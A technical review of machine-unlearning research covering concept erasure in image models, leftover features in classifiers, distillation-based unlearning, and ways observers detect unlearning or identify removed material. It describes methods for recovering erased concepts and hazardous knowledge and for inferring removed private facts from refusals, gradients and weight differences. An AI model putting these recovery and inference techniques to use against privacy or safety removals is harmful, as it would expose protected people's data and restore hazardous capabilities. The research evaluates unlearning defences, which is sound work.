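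Prompts that use more specific words can also bring a concept back. When Saha and colleagues removed a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as "car", still produced it more than 80% of the time in six categories. A replacement target for "vehicle" doesn't specify what the model should produce for "car". Removing the members one by one worked better than removing the category by name.

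### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a concept can disappear from a model's pictures. In avoidance, the concept's name no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model could still draw it. In destruction, the model can no longer draw the concept, so prompting with its name produces the nearest thing the model can still draw.

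They removed ten objects and three styles with several methods, then searched for whatever was left. The table includes two of their tests. The first was an automatic search for an input that brings the concept back. In the second, the edited model finished a picture that the original model had started.

| Method | Prompt with the name | Input search | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts recognised |
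|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The five methods look alike under ordinary prompts, but the input search separates them. Lu and colleagues class UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance. Gradient ascent and Task Vector come closest to destruction. Task Vector trains a copy of the model further on the concept, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. These two methods also damage unrelated concepts the most, so some of their low return rates may only reflect a model that has become worse at drawing anything.

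The choice of layers seems to matter more than the choice between the targets of ESD-x and UCE. ESD-x and ESD-u push away from the concept in the same way but train different layers, and the table shows a 34-point difference in their return rates under input search. UCE and ESD-x have different targets but both edit the cross-attention layers, and their rates differ by only 5 points. However, UCE also calculates its weights in one step while ESD-x trains them, so the effects of target and method could be cancelling out. In another test, which added noise during generation, the advantage of ESD-u over ESD-x shrank to 3 points (27.7% against 30.7%).

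A model's ability to finish a picture is weaker evidence that it retains the concept, because the started picture already contains some of it. Lu and colleagues' other sign of destruction, a consistent replacement image, is also ambiguous. Gradient ascent tended to settle on one alternative, while ESD produced varied pictures. But ESD trains the model towards something close to its unconditional output, which is varied. A method that maps Grumpy Cat to "cat" would give consistent pictures however much of the concept the model retained.

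### Later fine-tuning of image models

People often fine-tune public image models to add a style or a face. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported that this could bring back removed concepts even when the new images were unrelated to them. In one example, training on images of randomly chosen celebrities restored an erased concept.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) fine-tuned edited models on pictures of the removed concept and took the concept's quick return as evidence that the edit had only suppressed it. This is less convincing without a comparison to a model never trained on the concept, since that model could also learn it from the pictures. Recovery after training on unrelated pictures is better evidence, because the model can't have learned the concept from them.

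*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on where the edit sits in the network. Each attention layer has several heads that process the image in parallel. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unedited model in three common ways and looked for heads whose outputs kept nearly the same main directions and size throughout. When they later fine-tuned models with a concept removed, these stable heads' outputs ended up closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs did.

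Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, therefore freezes the stable heads during unlearning and edits the rest. They report that this made removed concepts less likely to return under several kinds of fine-tuning, which is a little counterintuitive because later training changes the edited heads more than the stable ones.

### What stays inside a classifier

Image classifiers are simpler to examine because the last layer only compares an image's features with one list of weights per class. For example, a classifier with two features and three classes might have original weights of (1, 0) for "airplane", (−0.5, 0.87) for "ship" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "bird". If each photograph's features equal the weights of its class, an airplane photograph scores 1 for "airplane" and −0.5 for each of the others.

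Reversing the airplane weights to (−1, 0) gives the photograph a score of −1 for "airplane" and still −0.5 for the others, so the model never answers "airplane". A ship still scores highest for "ship", by 1 to 0.5. The model passes every test of its answers, but the features of airplane photographs are unchanged, and a new last layer could identify them immediately.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) show in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that something like this happens in practice. They removed classes from CIFAR-10 models, froze the features and trained a new last layer on all ten classes.

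| Model | Removed class recognised | With a new last layer | With a new last layer, three classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 67.3% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0% | 67.1% | 73.9% |

The retrained row shows that features learned from other classes are enough to recognise 77% of a class the model has never seen, so the 92.5% for random labels overstates how much of the removed class remains. The excess over retraining is about 15 points. With one class removed from CIFAR-100, less of the class was recoverable after random labels than after retraining (79.0% against 85.2%), but the excess returned when Gao and colleagues removed ten classes.

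Gradient ascent changed the features more than random labels did, which fits its better result in Lu and colleagues' tests. But the amount left behind can vary widely for the same target. When Gao and colleagues trained only the last layer on random labels, the features stayed exactly as they were in the original model, yet recognition of the removed class still fell to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly better than when they trained the whole network.

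Another test tied the last layer to the average features of each class, so that training couldn't just reverse a few weights. The model unlearned with random labels still recognised the removed class 81% of the time. Another method, UNSIR, reduced this to 13%, or 31% with a new last layer, while keeping 92% accuracy on the other classes. Its recognition of the removed class is well below the retrained model's, so UNSIR removes more than retraining would.

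A difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one doesn't always mean that the unlearned model still has the knowledge. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared the features of seven kinds of unlearned model with those of ten retrained models. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the retrained models scored 0.78–0.84 with one another on the removed class, while no unlearned model scored above 0.63 with the retrained ones.

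They then trained some of the models on five images of the removed class. The retrained models that recovered the class needed 44–48 passes over the images, while models unlearned with the SSD method needed 25–35. Models unlearned with the Amnesiac method never recovered it within the test, although their similarity score was only 0.09. The evidence is thin, with three runs per method, but it suggests that Amnesiac's features differ because they are disrupted, not because they still hold the class.

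*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found a similar range of outcomes in language models. It sorts them by whether further training can reverse the forgetting and whether unlearning ruined the model's other abilities. Irreversible forgetting that left those abilities intact was exceptionally hard to achieve, and the paper identifies one apparent case.

### Training towards the ideal output

All these targets are imperfect, so perhaps a better one would remove the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the best target a developer could hope for, the predictions of a model that never learned the material. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then trained two networks to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages:

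- a copy of the bilingual model;
- a new network with random starting weights.

The copy and the new network ended up with almost the same predictions as the English-only model. But when Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the copy learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. They got the same result in a second experiment, where they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

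The two networks had the same target, so their different starting weights must explain the gap. Even with a perfect target, the bilingual model learned only to behave as if it didn't know Korean.

Training a new network also worked with imperfect teachers. Lee and colleagues unlearned models with GradDiff, maximum entropy and RMU, then trained new networks to imitate them. Each new network relearned the removed skill more slowly than its teacher. The target still made some difference, because a network trained to imitate a worse teacher is worse itself. In the arithmetic test, RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the removed skills, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy. The network that imitated RMU was less resistant to relearning than the one that imitated maximum entropy.

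Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as retraining. Their cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights before the imitation step:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α makes the removal harder to reverse but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost.

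These were small models, and the removed skills made up a large part of what they knew, so the results may not apply to removing one person's biography. Lee and colleagues also didn't use a teacher trained on refusals, which might pass on more of the knowledge it was meant to lose. If such a teacher still gives the remaining tokens of a true answer a high probability once the answer has begun, a student could learn them by imitating its predictions on text that contains the start of the answer.

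## Whether an observer can tell what was removed

Even if an unlearned model never produces a removed answer, an observer may be able to tell that the model was unlearned, or work out which author, question or concept the developer removed. Knowing only that a model was unlearned does little harm, though it helps an attacker choose which models to probe. Identifying what was removed is more serious because it can defeat the purpose of the removal.

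*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant trained to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses that one, the refusal suggests the link. The paper's second example is a legal assistant that refuses questions about one company's pending purchase of another. In both cases the question contains the secret, so hiding the answer doesn't protect it.

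*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about image models. If a public model can draw many people, its ability to draw any one of them is not secret. But a list of the few people whose likenesses were removed shows whom the provider chose to protect, and an attacker can use it to choose whose likeness to try to recover.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose an observer knows that a developer removed one of 200 authors but not which one, so each author starts with a probability of 0.5%. The model refuses 95% of questions about the removed author and 0.5% of questions about the others. The observer asks about one author and gets a refusal. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this is the removed author become

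$$\frac{1}{199}\times\frac{0.95}{0.005} \approx 0.95$$

which is a probability of about 49%. A second, independent refusal multiplies the odds by 190 again, to about 181 to 1, or more than 99%.

The rate of refusals about other authors matters a great deal. In Singh and colleagues' test of JensUn, it was 3.4% overall and ranged from 0.5% to 9.0% by topic. Using these rates for the other authors gives:

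| Refusals about other authors | After one refusal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3.4% | 12% | 80% | 99% |
| 9.0% | 5% | 36% | 86% |

Over-refusal therefore gives the removed author some cover, but only for a few more questions, and it makes the model worse for everyone else.

These figures assume that each refusal is independent evidence, which isn't true of rewordings of the same question. Singh and colleagues asked each of 400 neighbouring questions in ten wordings, and the model refused 3.4% of the time. If those refusals had fallen at random, about 71% of the questions would have had none. Instead, 88% had none, so the refusals were concentrated on a few questions. An observer therefore learns more by asking a new question about the same author than by rewording an old one.

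If the model instead invents a plausible answer about the removed author, an observer who doesn't know the truth learns almost nothing, because the model is about equally likely to give a fluent answer about any author. The observer's probability that this author was the one removed stays near 0.5%.

An observer who knows some of the facts can do better. If 90% of answers about the removed author are wrong, compared with 10% for the others, an author has a 4% chance of being the removed one after one wrong answer and a 29% chance after two. Asking the same question repeatedly might also help, because a model trained on several invented answers could output that an author's father is a florist and later that he is a dentist. But an ordinary model's answers also vary when the model is uncertain, so inconsistent answers would be weaker evidence than a refusal.

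### Detecting that a model was unlearned

Chen and colleagues tested their classifier, which detects unlearned models, on Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They used RMU and NPO separately to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from each model.

One version of the classifier takes the model's replies as input, and another takes the model's activations just before it scores the next token. Random guessing would be right half the time.

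Hazardous questions make detection easy, because unlearned models often answer them incoherently. Replies to other questions can look perfectly normal. In one example from Chen and colleagues, both the original Yi-34B and its RMU version correctly answered a question about clustering algorithms and gave a sensible explanation. The classifier could still often tell such replies apart:

| RMU model, written replies only | WMDP questions | MMLU questions | General chat |
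|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classifier trained only on WMDP replies | 95% | 52% | 55% |

The last row shows that the classifier must also be trained on replies to ordinary questions. Otherwise it learns to recognise the incoherent text, and its accuracy on other text is close to chance.

After RMU, unlearning in Zephyr-7B could be detected from its replies to MMLU questions with only 54% accuracy. Detection using activations was generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated prompts for all the RMU models. After NPO, Zephyr-7B could be identified as unlearned from its written replies alone 99–100% of the time.

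The difference comes from how the two methods change the model. NPO pushes the model away from its old answers without specifying what it should produce instead, and the resulting drift also affects its replies on other subjects. Chen and colleagues found a clear shift in the final layer's activations, which directly determine the model's output.

RMU edits only a few layers, and its retain term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. On unrelated prompts, the shift in activations was visible in the edited layers but not as a simple shift in the final layer, so the output of smaller models changed very little. In Yi-34B, the shift appeared in several layers and was easier to detect in the text.

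Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. That may be right, but the four models also come from different developers, so size isn't the only difference. The classifier also needs examples from both the original and the unlearned model, and classifiers trained on Llama-3.1-8B worked poorly on the other models. But the classifier judges one reply at a time, so an observer with many replies could probably do better than the figures for text.

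The experiments show that an observer who detects unlearning can then identify the removed material. The observer could use statistics such as the entropy of the unlearned model's predictions to pick out prompts from the forget set with more than 70% accuracy. The experiments did not include refusals or invented answers, so they can't show which replacement target is hardest to detect.

### Identifying a single removed question

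Deepak and colleagues directly tested whether an observer could identify what a model had unlearned, using 258 unlearned models. Another version of their paper, *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), gives the details. The models were copies of Llama-2-7B, and most had unlearned a single question and its answer, from either TOFU or RWKU. The observer received five questions and had to say which one the model had unlearned.

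| What the observer used | Removed question identified |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| The model's written answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| How unlikely the model found each question | 19.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the add-on weights relative to the other layers | 99.0% |

The other methods used 101 models, but GPT-4 judged only the 71 that had unlearned TOFU questions, because it might already know the facts about real people in RWKU. It chose correctly for 16 of the 71 (22.5%), and guessing would give about 14.

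An observer with access to the weights, however, could usually identify the removed question. The gradient for a question shows how much the model's loss on that question would change if its weights changed slightly. Repeatedly training a model to forget one question leaves an unusually large gradient for that question. This effect was strongest in the small set of add-on weights that the developer had trained, so comparing the gradients there with those in the rest of the network singled out the removed question. The method still worked 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates, and it found the right question for 27 of 30 models when the candidates were all 2,878 questions in RWKU.

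The observer's 99% accuracy depends on the add-on being separate from the original weights. Using only gradients from the other layers, the observer was right 33% of the time. A developer could remove the easiest signal by merging the add-on into the model before publishing it, but an observer with the original model could recover the change by subtracting the original weights.

Mou and colleagues report using gradient difference (GradDiff) for all their experiments, although the abstract mentions four unlearning methods. The models therefore weren't trained to refuse, so the poor result for text doesn't mean that refusals are safe.

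Some models had also forgotten very little, and nobody could identify a removed question from a correct answer. After 600 passes, one of them still correctly said that the author Evelyn Desmet came from "the beautiful city of Brussels". It switched to Montreal only at 700 passes.

More thorough unlearning made the gradient signal stronger, as did removing more questions about the same author. Mou and colleagues suggest that training on plausible alternatives might leave less of a trace, but they did not test this.

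### Identifying removed entities from refusals

In September 2026, Au and colleagues tested what an observer can learn from written replies alone when unlearned models refuse. They applied DPO, NPO and LUNAR to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They used the benchmarks TOFU, PISTOL, which consists of invented contracts, and DUSK, in which the removed and retained material overlap.

Au and colleagues identified the removed entity in every run where only one had been removed (an author in TOFU, or a pair of companies in PISTOL). They then tried to reconstruct the removed questions, counting one as recovered if another language model judged that a reconstructed question covered the same topic. On average they recovered 86% of the removed questions on DUSK, 87% on TOFU and 95% on PISTOL.

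The methods left different patterns of refusals. These are averages over the three benchmarks, and the last column measures how much the model's replies overlapped with the true answers:

| Method | Removed questions recovered | Share of reconstructions that were correct | ROUGE with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% | 0.23 |
| NPO | 94% | 53% | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% | 0.12 |

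LUNAR's refusals were narrower, so they exposed fewer of the removed questions but produced fewer false positives. NPO hid the answers best but still exposed nearly all the questions. On PISTOL, its replies shared no words with the true answers, yet Au and colleagues recovered 96% of the removed questions. A low leakage score therefore doesn't indicate whether the removed questions are hidden.

Grouping NPO with refusal methods is a little odd because its standard loss has no refusal target. Models trained with NPO evidently gave enough refusal-like replies for the test to work. A method trained on invented answers would have been the most useful comparison, but the experiments did not include one.

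Over-refusal made the search harder without protecting the removed entity. In PISTOL, the models also refused questions about related contracts. Even an exhaustive search of every possible question identified the wrong pair of companies in 11% of runs, but Au and colleagues' more selective search found the right pair every time. Au and colleagues also doubt varying the wording of refusals would help much, since an observer can recognise a refusal by its meaning.

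The test gives the observer an advantage, because Au and colleagues assume the observer can see many of the retained questions, and the removed entity's name appears in them. This assumption seems realistic for a public figure, since anyone can list likely names and questions. A private patient's name would be harder to guess.

It is harder to tell how many entities were removed than which ones. When Au and colleagues removed two entities at once, those two always ranked above all the others, but the estimated number of removals was correct in only 26 of 36 runs.

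### Telling removed facts from facts never learned

A refusal is less revealing if the model gives the same reply about things it never knew. Au and colleagues saw a hint of this with LUNAR on Gemma-7B, where the model refused questions about the removed entity just as it refused questions about unknown entities. A simpler version of their search had trouble with this combination, but the full version succeeded.

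Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026) organised a competition on this problem, described in *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on biographies of fictional actors in Italian, Spanish, French and German, then removed some of the actors with one of five methods. Competing teams could look inside the models and had to say whether each actor had been retained, had been removed or had never been in the training data.

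The teams had low F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's members a team finds with the share of its guesses that are correct. The best average over the three classes was 0.356, and no team scored above 0.18 for removed actors.

These scores look even weaker given the class sizes. In the dataset, 64% of the actors are retained, 16% removed and 20% never used. Guessing at random in those proportions would give expected F1 scores of about 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20, which average 0.33. If the test set had the same proportions, the best team did barely better than guessing.

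This is weak evidence that removed actors looked like actors the models had never seen, as the retraining ideal requires. The best team's score for retained actors was 0.67, also close to chance, so the methods may have missed removals because they couldn't reliably recognise even what the models still knew.

Savelli and colleagues found removed actors slightly easier to recognise after "preference optimization", which here encourages replies such as "I don't know". This agrees with Au and colleagues' results, but the differences between methods were small and their results mostly overlapped.

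### Unusual confidence

In image classifiers, unusual confidence can reveal a forgotten example. Suppose a classifier typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for photographs in its training set and 0.90 for new ones. If it gives "ship" a probability of only 0.02 for a photograph of a ship, that value is typical of neither group, and an observer may suspect that the developer unlearned the photograph.

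Bad Teacher's attack score of 28% in Mirlach and colleagues' comparison fits this pattern. A score so far below 50% means that the model's outputs showed less familiarity with the forgotten images than with new ones.

Comparing the model before and after unlearning, which researchers have studied since at least 2021, can reveal still more. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the ResNet-18 image classifier, this comparison exposes forgotten examples better than ordinary tests on the original model do. Many of the retained examples also became easier to identify as training data after the unlearning, so removing one person's data can weaken the privacy of people who didn't request a removal.

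*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports similar evidence for language models. It describes a model fine-tuned on 300 extra strings, 100 of which contained personal information. As unlearning continued, the model's losses on the personal strings moved closer to those of a model that had never seen them. But after ten passes, an attack that used the remaining difference was still right nearly 80% of the time.

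### Evidence for image models

There is little evidence on whether observers can identify removed concepts in image models. Deng and colleagues describe their October 2026 paper as the first systematic study of the question. In their setup, the observer has the original and edited weights and a long list of words that includes the removed concepts. The method compares the two sets of weights and, within seconds, reports which concepts were likely removed and how many, without generating any images. They tested it on image and video models with several unlearning methods and found it much more accurate than brute-force search.

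Changed weights can reveal which concept was removed. An observer with the original and edited matrices can run each word through both and see which output moved most. In the small UCE example, the exact edit moved the removed concept's output almost three times as far as its neighbour's.

The choice of substitute doesn't change that ratio, so "Grumpy Cat" would stand out whether the developer replaced it with "cat" or with "sky". Deng and colleagues' method also examines which inputs the edit affects and discards information about the new outputs. A better replacement target therefore offers little protection against this kind of observer.

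Real edits are messier, because they change many layers and can strongly affect neighbouring concepts. The method also needs the original weights, which are often public for open models such as Stable Diffusion. An observer could not use it if the company kept its original model private.

An observer who sees only the pictures might still be able to tell what was removed. Most people know what a famous actor looks like, even if they don't know an obscure author's birthplace. If a model draws every actor correctly except one, a plausible stranger in that actor's place is almost as conspicuous as a refusal. For a little-known artist, the observer couldn't easily tell whether the developer had removed the style or the model had never learned it. There seem to be no experiments that compare replacement targets by how easily an observer can tell what was removed.

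### Leaving a trace on purpose

Some methods make the removed material easy to recognise by design. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, want a language model to lose the knowledge and then refuse politely instead of writing gibberish. To do this, they separate removed and retained questions by their energy. With z_v as the score of token v, and leaving out an adjustable temperature, this is

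$$E = -\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The energy is low when at least one token has a high score, which usually means the model has a confident answer. Training raises the energy for questions about the removed concept, and the system refuses to answer whenever the energy exceeds a threshold.

An observer with access to the raw scores could use energy to detect a change that doesn't affect the probabilities. For example, subtracting 5 from every token's score raises the energy by 5 but leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the text, unchanged. In this system, the refusals also reveal the difference to people who see only the text. That suits the removal of hazardous knowledge but not a patient's confidential request for removal.

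Unlearning can also serve as an ownership mark. In *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a developer picks 100 obscure questions that the model answers confidently, trains it to stop giving those answers, and keeps the list secret. If another company's model also doesn't give those answers, it is probably a copy.

The mark worked on all 100 questions for versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced general ability only slightly, with Qwen's average accuracy over 18 tasks falling from 64.0% to 63.1%. The owner knows exactly where to look for the mark, unlike the observers in the other experiments.

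The mark fades with further training. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, 87% of the questions still passed the test based on the old answers' probabilities, but after 20,000 steps only 23% did. That might still be suspicious if unrelated models are missing almost none of the answers, but the owner's case would be much weaker.

The test based on written replies counts a question as a match when the reply shares essentially no words with the old answer, so a model that refuses most obscure questions could look stolen even if it isn't. The owner should therefore also check that the suspect model answers similar questions that aren't on the list.
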